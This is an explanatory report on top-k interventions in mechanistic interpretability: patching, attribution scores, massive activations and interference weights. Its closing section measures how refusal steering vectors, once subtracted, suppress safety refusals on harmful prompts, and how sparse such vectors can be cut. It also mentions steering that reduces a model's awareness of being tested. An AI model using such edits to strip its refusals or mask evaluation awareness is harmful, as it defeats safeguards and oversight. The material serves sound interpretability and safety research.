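# When editing only the largest components of a model's representation captures the real effect

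## What does editing only the largest components mean, and what does it assume?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Its central method is intervention, in which a researcher changes part of a model while it runs and measures the effect on the output. Language models have too many parts for anyone to study them all. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 attention heads and about 37,000 neurons, and larger models have far more. Researchers therefore score the parts, change only the k highest-scoring ones, and treat the rest, called the tail, as negligible. This is a top-k intervention. It often works, but it can fail with no warning in the scores, because the tail's total may not be negligible even when each part in it is small.

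### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. There is one such vector at each token position, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write its update at layer i as

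r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) is the output of its MLP block, a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one number for each possible next token. A higher logit makes a token more likely.

The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads run in parallel and that the block's output is the sum of their outputs. The MLP block works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

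Researchers can also learn a new set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the decomposition as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and the corresponding f(x) measures how strongly that feature is active. b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training favors a small error and few active features, but using fewer features tends to increase the error.

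In this report, "component" means any unit an intervention can change: a coordinate of a vector, a neuron, a head, an SAE feature, an edge between two units, or a weight.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablating a component means replacing its value with one that lacks the information of interest. The simplest replacement is zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero gave noisy results, and suggests this is because zero is arbitrary and later components may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. The paper instead used the component's mean over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever they share. Another method, resample ablation, inserts the value the component takes on some other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and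 Saunders, 2024) found that small changes in ablation method could considerably change the conclusion about the same set of components.

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component with the saved value. If the logits shift from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English statements about where a building stands, so patching components that deal only with English, or only with locations in general, should have no effect. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for Rome minus the logit for Paris.

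Unlike ablation, which removes part of the representation, steering adds a vector to it. The researcher picks a direction v, such as one associated with refusing requests, and replaces the residual stream h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

### The recipe

Much work with these tools follows the same steps:

1. Choose a basis, meaning the set of units into which to divide the representation.
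2. Give each component a score.
3. Rank the components and keep the top k, or all those above a threshold.
4. Intervene on the top k alone, or on everything except the top k.
5. Measure the output, and compare it with the output when the same intervention covers every component.

In steering, researchers keep the largest entries of the steering vector and set the rest to zero. Attribution patching estimates every component's patching effect at once by multiplying the change in the component's value by the gradient of the output, so researchers need to examine only the components with the largest estimates. In pruning, they remove low-scoring components or edges and call what remains a circuit. In model editing, they change only the few weights or layers that score highest for a fact.

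*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subset of components or connections that recovers a substantial part of the model's performance on a task under a stated intervention and evaluation procedure. The procedure matters because the same subset can pass under one procedure and fail under another.

### Measuring what the top k recover

Let E(S) be the change in some output measure when the intervention covers only the components in the set S. Then

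recovered effect = E(top k) / E(all)

A value of 0.9 means that the top k components alone produce 90% of the full intervention's effect. The ratio can also exceed one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently make the correct answer less likely, and an analysis that omits them can seem to recover more than the whole effect.

Work on circuits uses two related ratios. Let m(C) be the average of the output measure when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit C, let m(M) be its value in the intact model, and let m(∅) be its value after ablation of everything. Write M∖C for the model without the circuit. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both use

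faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness should be near one, but completeness, despite its name, should be near zero, because it is the share of the behaviour that remains when the circuit is removed. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the intact model, 0 for the fully ablated model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, and 1.2 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is 0.9, which is good, but completeness is 0.3, so the components assumed to be negligible can still produce almost a third of the behaviour.

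The two scores in this example add up to 1.2. They would sum to one if the components' contributions were additive. A sum above one suggests redundancy, where the circuit and the remainder can each do some of what the other does, while a sum below one suggests that each depends on the other. Once both scores are computed, checking additivity requires no further measurements.

Completeness is one form of a more general check called the complement test, which applies the intervention to the tail alone to see whether that also has an effect. For a steering vector, this means steering with only the entries that the top-k version discarded. *LAWFUL* (2026) tests both the circuit and its complement with a change in the input. In one run, the change reaches the model through the circuit alone, and everything else keeps its original value. In the other, it reaches every component except the circuit.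 Miller and colleagues list four versions, since a researcher can destroy or restore the signal in either the circuit or its complement. The earlier studies they survey each used a different combination of such choices.

### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

A high recovered effect supports the claim that the top k components are sufficient, meaning that changing them alone changes the output. Showing that they are also necessary, meaning that the effect would disappear without them, requires separate evidence, although people often take a high recovered effect to support both claims.

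Heimersheim and Nanda connect the two claims to the two directions of patching. Copying values from a normal run into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into a normal run (noising) tests whether the original values were necessary. Their logic-gate example shows that neither result implies the other. Suppose component C is active only if A and B both are. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A changes nothing because B is still intact, so a researcher who ran only the noising experiment would conclude that neither A nor B mattered.

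Patching and ablation can give different results even in very simple models. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealised model in which several components carry the same decision. The effect of patching a component depends on the contrast between its values on the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its value on a single prompt. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. If a component has the value 5 on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but zero ablation removes all 5. Conversely, if several components each carry enough contrast to flip the decision, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one of them may have no effect.

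Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem in a real model. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit alone reached 87% of that, falling short by 0.46. But they point out that if a model ran two identical circuits side by side and needed only one, either would pass this test. So they set a stricter standard of completeness, which requires that for every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model leave similar performance. (The completeness ratio above covers only the case where K is the entire circuit.) There are far too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets showed little difference, but a greedy search found some for which the two differed by as much as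 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete even though it was close to sufficient.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring error, which is to assume that if an intervention controls a behaviour, it also reveals how the model normally produces it. On their account, a successful patch or steering vector shows only a way to control the model's behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how even successful control can mislead, because a patched direction can combine two unrelated ones. One differs between the prompts but has no effect downstream, and the other affects the output but plays no part in the distinction under study. Patching the combined direction changes the output as intended, even though the model was using neither direction for the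 task.

### Four assumptions

Editing only the largest components assumes that scores track causal effects, that effects roughly add, that the components left out have a small total effect, and that the basis suits the computation. The first assumption can fail even when the scores are exact. For example, noising the two redundant components above one at a time gives each a score of zero. Gradient-based scores introduce further errors.

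A decent argument for additivity is that the residual stream is a sum and logits are a nearly linear function of it, so a component that writes a fixed amount in favour of "Mary" adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are additive in logits. They are not additive in probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The argument is weaker for components that feed into each other, and weaker still under self-repair, where other components compensate for an ablation.

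Additivity is also hard to check from the usual data. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference would still add 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Patching one component at a time generally can't answer this, because it never sets both heads independently. Kadu and colleagues tested the missing combinations on one connection in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. This result supports additivity, but it covers a single connection in a small model, and they call it exploratory.

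### Why a small tail can still matter

The word "small" in the third assumption is ambiguous. Suppose a vector has 1,000 entries, of which 10 equal 1.0 and 990 equal 0.02, and the output is the sum of the entries. The large entries contribute 10 to the vector's squared length, and the small ones contribute 990 × 0.0004, or about 0.4. Most people would keep only the top 10 entries, since they account for 96% of the squared length.

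Most of the sum, however, comes from the small entries. The large entries contribute 10 and the small ones contribute 990 × 0.02 = 19.8, for a total of 29.8, so the top 10 recover 34% of the effect. A complement test, which edits only the small entries, would reveal the mistake because they produce the other 66%.

If each small entry instead has a random sign, the squared length stays the same, but the small entries mostly cancel. Their total is typically about 0.02 × √990, or 0.6, positive or negative, so the output is close to 10 and the top 10 give nearly the whole effect. The entries have the same sizes in both cases, so size alone can't show whether the tail matters. A tail matters when its entries tend to shift the output in the same direction, even if some don't. If 60% of the small entries are positive and 40% negative, the tail still adds about 4, and the recovered effect drops to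 72%.

Researchers disagree about whether the tails in real models are small. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse units of computation. In one test, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model selected for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss within that same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. A small average increase in loss on ordinary text may also hide a much larger one on some rare behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found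 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### The same vector, sparse and dense

The fourth assumption concerns the first step of the recipe, the choice of axes. The vector (1, 1) has equal entries, so keeping only the top entry means picking one arbitrarily and losing half the squared length. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one points along the vector, the same vector has coordinates (1.41, 0), and the top entry holds the full length. Intervening on both coordinates has the same effect with either set of axes, but the effect of a top-1 intervention depends on which set we use.

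The contrast grows with the number of dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a rotation can turn a vector of length 1 along a single axis into one with 4,096 entries of 1/64 each. The top 10 entries then hold about 0.24% of its squared length.

The choice of axes for the residual stream looks arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged; in their terms, it has no privileged basis. But Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. That would make a large residual-stream coordinate partly a by-product of training.

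Learning a basis doesn't guarantee a unique one. Joshi and colleagues observe that if an autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input, any invertible remixing of its features does equally well. A preference for sparsity narrows the options, but several different sparse solutions can score about the same. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) search for axes explicitly by rotating neuron weights to find directions that, when projected onto the model's vocabulary, have a few extreme values and many near zero.

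There is a stronger case for treating neurons as natural units, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, and a rotation at that point would change what the network computes. The choice of units greatly affects how many are needed to explain a behaviour. On subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"), Marks and colleagues needed about 100 SAE nodes to explain most of the behaviour of a small model, Pythia-70M, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. For Gemma-2-2B the figures were 500 and 50,000. But Marks and colleagues counted the coordinates of any internal vector as neurons, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. Arora and colleagues studied the same task in Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used MLP activations just before the block's final matrix instead of its outputs just after. When they also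 used a better scoring method, around 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

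## Largest by what measure?

After choosing a basis, a researcher scores the components. Different scoring methods can rank the same components very differently. For example, a small value in a vector may determine the output even when the largest value is irrelevant to the task.

### Magnitude and squared length

The simplest score is a component's absolute value. Its share of the representation's squared length gives the same ranking, because squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values, but it makes the top few components look more dominant.

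Large language models are an awkward case for both scores. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B on short texts, about 40,000 numbers at a given layer. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. On these figures, the four largest account for more than 95% of the squared length.

These massive activations sit in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Their values hardly change with the text. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set these four activations to zero at one layer, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four values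 of median size did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model therefore depends on these values as constants, and they carry almost no information about the task.

The main known function of massive activations is to manage attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to attend somewhere. According to *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026), models use a few tokens with little meaning to absorb the excess attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that a few early MLP blocks produce the huge values, and that the normalization step before each later block turns them into nearly the same vector on every prompt, which gives the heads a fixed target. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations appear abruptly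 in one layer and then keep a stable direction. Massive activations may have other functions too. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the top six activations in Pythia 160M. Accuracy fell from 41% to 21%, and the share of predictions that survived small adversarial changes to the input fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. Zeroing six random activations changed both only slightly.

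Ranking components by how much they differ between two prompts removes anything constant across them, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. At the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation varies by about 141 from text to text, while a coordinate of median size varies by about 0.3. The massive coordinate can therefore still show the largest difference, even though replacing it with its average doesn't hurt the model's performance.

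### Attribution patching

A better score would also account for how strongly the output responds to a component. Activation patching measures this exactly, but it needs a separate run of the model for each component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components to patch for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

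Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's value on the original prompt and a + δ its value on the other prompt. Let M be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of this component alone. A Taylor expansion gives the patching effect as

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here g is the gradient of M at a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

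estimated effect = g·δ

Computing δ for every component takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts, and computing every g takes one backward pass, so three passes are enough to score the whole model. Because the score is δ times g, a component that changes by 100 but has zero gradient scores zero, while one that changes by 0.1 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.5.

The estimate is exact if M is linear in a, and close if δ is small. But patching replaces the whole value, so δ is often large and the estimate can be far off. For example, when only one key changes (the vector that a head compares with its query to decide how much to attend to a token), the attention weight follows a sigmoid curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is flat at both ends. Suppose z is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the other, and the output is the weight itself. Patching lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a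 change of −0.878. But the slope at z = 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimate is 0.0025 × (−8), or −0.020, about a forty-fifth of the true effect. A component whose true and estimated effects are both −0.03 would rank above this one.

If the researcher starts from the other prompt, the slope is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.84, which is nearly right. So the same component can look negligible or decisive depending on the direction of the patch.

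### False negatives and their fixes

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys, apparently because of the flat regions just described. Their fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the sigmoid example, this would give the exact answer.

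They also found that cancellation can cause false negatives. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01. GradDrop, their fix, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to break up the cancellation, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It needs one backward pass per layer. AtP\* is attribution patching with both fixes.

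Kramár and colleagues suggest using these estimates as a filter, then patching the k highest-scoring components. This reveals which of those scores were too high, but it can miss an important component whose score was too low for it to be patched. They therefore also patch random subsets of the components and use the results to bound the effect of any single component outside the top k. The bound applies to each component separately, so 10,000 missed components with effects of up to 0.01 each could have a combined effect as large as 100.

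Attribution patching's errors can be large even for the top-ranked components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

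Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the component rather than to the component's own activation function. They propose adding the second term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass. They also treat a high ratio of this term to the first as a warning sign. In the sigmoid example, the warning is more useful than the correction. The ratio is about 4, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3, but the corrected estimate is still only −0.098.

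Their measurements are similarly mixed. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. The correction moved the GPT-2 head from 27th to 12th in the ranking. But on the "Mary" and "John" task in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%.

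### Averaging the gradient along the way

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient over the path between the two values:

estimated effect = δ · (average of g between a and a + δ)

In the sigmoid example, the slopes at z = 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.111. Multiplying that average by −8 gives −0.89, close to the true value of −0.878.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied this idea to edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components. Its version, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' token embeddings in several proportions, typically five, and averages the gradients. The paper used both methods to choose circuits from the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and measured the circuits' faithfulness on six tasks.

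EAP-IG matched or beat plain EAP on all six tasks. When the task was to name the country for a given capital, its faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject-verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, plain EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, and the circuit fails without that edge. But on the "Mary" and "John" task, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits missed part of the behaviour because their scores were approximate, even though a more faithful circuit of the same size existed.

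EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer than plain EAP's to the exact patching scores, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. It did better mainly on the top 50 or so edges. A method can therefore choose the top k edges well but rank the rest poorly, and a faithful circuit is not evidence that the low scores were accurate.

Hanna and colleagues also point out an extreme case in which plain attribution patching would give every component a score of zero. Some researchers measure the effect of a patch by KL divergence, which quantifies how far the output probabilities have moved from the unpatched model's. In the unpatched model, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient there is also zero.

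### What RelP changes

Relevance patching (RelP) is as cheap as attribution patching but alters the gradient on purpose. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, leave the forward pass as it is and change four rules in the backward pass:

- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size. RelP treats that divisor as a constant.
- The activation function SiLU computes x·σ(x). RelP treats σ(x) as a constant.
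- In the attention block, RelP treats the attention weights as constants.
- Where the network multiplies two signals together, RelP halves the gradient, so that it doesn't count the product twice.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the result as the change times the gradient, as before, but with the gradient taken through a replacement model that has the same forward pass as the original.

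A wrong gradient can give better estimates than the true one because the true gradient describes only tiny changes. SiLU has its minimum near x = −1.28, where its slope is zero. If patching raises x from there to 3, the output rises by about 3.1, but the true gradient predicts no change. RelP uses σ(−1.28), or 0.22, as the slope and predicts a rise of 0.93, which is still far too low but no longer makes the component look irrelevant.

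For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the "Mary" and "John" task, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. Jafari and colleagues report smaller gains for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues used RelP scores to find their 200-neuron circuits. They report that RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all their settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. RelP brought no improvement for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

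The attention rule treats the attention weights as constants, so no gradient reaches the queries and keys, and a component that matters only because it changes where a head attends gets a score of zero. Kramár and colleagues found many of their false negatives in the queries and keys, so RelP and AtP\* miss different components.

### Large weights that do harm

Researchers who want to read a model's algorithm from its weights also have to choose a score for ranking them, and the obvious first choice is size. In August 2026, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic tested how well this works in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread.

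The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it in terms of virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, calculated by multiplying together the matrices that connect them through the residual stream. The units were tokens, positions, output logits, and 4,096 learned features that replaced the MLP block. Each pair of connected units has its own virtual weight, about 331 million in all. But the residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so training can't set all these weights independently, and some are side effects of others. They call a virtual weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

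For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the token "IN" comes before the final "E". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output raises the logit of "utions". In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner, Wu and Batson scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad. They define it as an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that feeds directly into one token's logit, it is

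effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source unit and p is the probability of the token. When the token is already very unlikely, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and even a large weight has little effect. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the researcher removes the weight. A negative value means that the weight is harmful, since the model predicts better without it.

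The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved it down the list and raised "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Size is sometimes a useful guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful. Across the model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. Effectiveness separated them better, but not completely. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful.

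The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss on new text by 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The intact model's loss was 3.38 and uniform guessing would give 8.32, so removing 70% of the weights lost about 0.2% of the model's improvement over guessing. This is good evidence that that 70% is negligible for average performance, because the researchers removed those weights together.

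The remaining 15% of the 331 million weights still came to about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original model's size, seriously damaged performance. Helpfulness was also widely spread. In a sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average. The most helpful 2.4% of all weights, about 8 million or nearly three times the original parameter count, accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness. Reaching 99% took 13.6% of the weights, and each of the additional 37 million contributed very little. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better score would not fix this, and that a sparser description would need a different basis.

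### Scores based on correlation

Researchers also often choose SAE features whose activity rises and falls with a behaviour across many prompts, and then steer or ablate those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that scores measuring this kind of association generally can't determine the effect of an intervention, even with unlimited data. Suppose two features always have the same value on ordinary prompts, but the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first feature finds a perfect relationship, yet changing the first feature alone has no effect on the output. Researchers can't discover this from ordinary prompts, because the two features differ only when an intervention changes one of them.

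For example, when completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by a correlation-based method barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. This example was chosen after the results were seen, but the broader measurements agree with it. Across four models with SAEs, the gradient-based estimate of a feature's effect was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the effect implied by the regression, and small steering experiments closely matched the gradient.

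When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of the cases where anything changed. The regression was correct in 17% to 35%. It scored worse than chance partly because it used only the last token. If a feature was active only at earlier tokens, the regression predicted no change, which counted as an error.

The gradient has limits here too. When the researchers steered a feature by up to its highest observed activity, the gradient nearly always correctly predicted the direction of the effect. At five times that amount, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half the estimate's size.

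### When does a low score mean that a component is negligible?

Showing that a component is negligible requires changing it and seeing what happens to the output. A small magnitude, a small share of squared length or a weak correlation with the behaviour is not enough, because each is measured without changing the component.

A low attribution-patching score is better evidence, but only if the output changes roughly linearly between the two values. A researcher can check this with little compute by calculating the score from both prompts or by averaging the gradient along the path. If the scores disagree, the component needs exact patching. A low RelP score is reasonable evidence for an MLP neuron but provides no evidence about a query or a key.

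Exact patching or ablation can justify discarding a single component, but only for the inputs and replacement values the researcher used. Testing components one at a time doesn't justify discarding the whole tail of small components, because small effects can add up and redundant components can mask each other's effects. To justify that, the researcher has to change the entire tail at once, as Turner, Wu and Batson did when they removed 70% of the virtual weights together.

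## How much of a steering vector can be cut before steering stops working?

Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's tone, to suppress or induce refusals, and, in safety audits, to make a model less aware that it is being tested. Steering vectors are useful for studying top-k interventions because a researcher can delete any of a vector's entries and measure the behaviour again. Most of the measurements concern refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. In some models, deleting more than 80% of a refusal vector's entries hardly weakens it. How many entries a researcher can delete depends heavily on how they rank the entries and which effect of the vector they measure.

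### Building a vector and applying it

The usual recipe is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, saves the residual stream at one layer and token position, and subtracts the averages:

r = mean of h on harmful prompts − mean of h on harmless prompts

Each entry of r is the difference between the two sets' averages on one coordinate, so whatever the sets share, such as being instructions in English, cancels out. These averages are estimates, and they improve with more prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from small samples with a reference vector built from 500 pairs of activations, on 36 datasets. The similarity generally rose with sample size, but much faster on some datasets than on others. Sampling error matters most for the smallest entries, so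 some of them are probably noise in any such vector.

There are two main ways to apply the vector. One is to add it, which gives h + αr. The other is to project it out:

h becomes h − (h·r / r·r) r

Adding a multiple of r shifts every activation by the same amount, while projecting r out removes however much of r each activation contains. Suppose r has length 1 and two activations have components of 8 and 0 along it. Adding αr with α = −5 changes these components to 3 and −5, while projecting r out makes both 0. Projection normally has no strength setting, as *SteeringSafety* (2025) notes in its comparison of the methods.

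Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, add a direction to test whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and project it out for evidence of whether the behaviour needs it. In two models, a single direction passed both tests for refusals that come from safety training. For refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request, even five directions were not enough. The two refusal studies described next concern safety refusals, so their results may not carry over to other kinds of refusal.

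### Cutting a vector that is added

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They subtracted a refusal vector on harmful prompts to suppress refusal, added it on harmless prompts to induce refusal, and measured how often each model complied. In Gemma, subtracting the full vector raised compliance with harmful prompts from 0% to 80%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless prompts from 99% to 0%.

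They then set entries to zero in different orders. Two orders used integrated gradients, with or without multiplying by the entry, and gave similar results. With these orders, steering kept most of its effect until they had cut about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. It kept most of its effect up to about 80% when they cut the smallest entries first, and up to about 40% when they cut at random. The table gives Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts for the difference-in-means vector.

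| Entries cut | Lowest gradient first | Smallest first | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 33% | 80% | 82% | 75% |
| 53% | 78% | 79% | 52% |
| 84% | 77% | 61% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 18% | 14% |
| 98% | 27% | 8% | 3% |

Ranking entries by size works well for choosing the first half of the cuts but poorly near the end. With 5% of the entries left, the result is 60% under one ranking and 18% under another.

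The random cuts are the most surprising. If every entry contributed to the push and compliance were proportional to it, deleting 40% of the entries at random would remove about 40% of the effect. Cheng and colleagues infer that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many entries. The full vector may instead push much harder than necessary, so that 60% of the push is still enough. Steering with the full vector at 60% strength would help distinguish these explanations. If it worked as well as the randomly cut vector, the random cuts would be evidence of surplus strength and provide little evidence about redundancy.

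Some of the paper's other figures are consistent with steering vectors being stronger than necessary. One of its Llama vectors was trained on example responses instead of computed as a difference in means. Removing a random 78% of that vector's entries reduced compliance with harmful prompts only from 83% to 78%. If the entries' effects roughly add, the vector was several times stronger than necessary for this purpose.

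On either explanation, a small set of entries can be sufficient for steering without being necessary. In Llama, the nine entries with the highest gradients, out of 3,072, produced 83% compliance on a second set of harmful prompts, compared with 87% for the full vector. But a random sixth of the entries, which would include only one or two of those nine on average, still produced 67%, so we can't conclude that refusal is stored in just nine entries.

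Those nine entries suppress refusal when subtracted but barely induce it when added. Adding them lowered compliance with harmless prompts from 100% to only 95.5%, whereas adding the full vector lowered it to 3%. Measured as a change from the unsteered rates, the nine entries recover 0.95 of the full vector's effect for suppressing refusal and 0.05 for inducing it. Testing only suppression would have made the other 3,063 entries look negligible.

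Cutting components from a steering vector doesn't necessarily reduce its side effects. Gemma's perplexity on ordinary text was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 after cutting 84% of the vector's components, using gradients to choose which.

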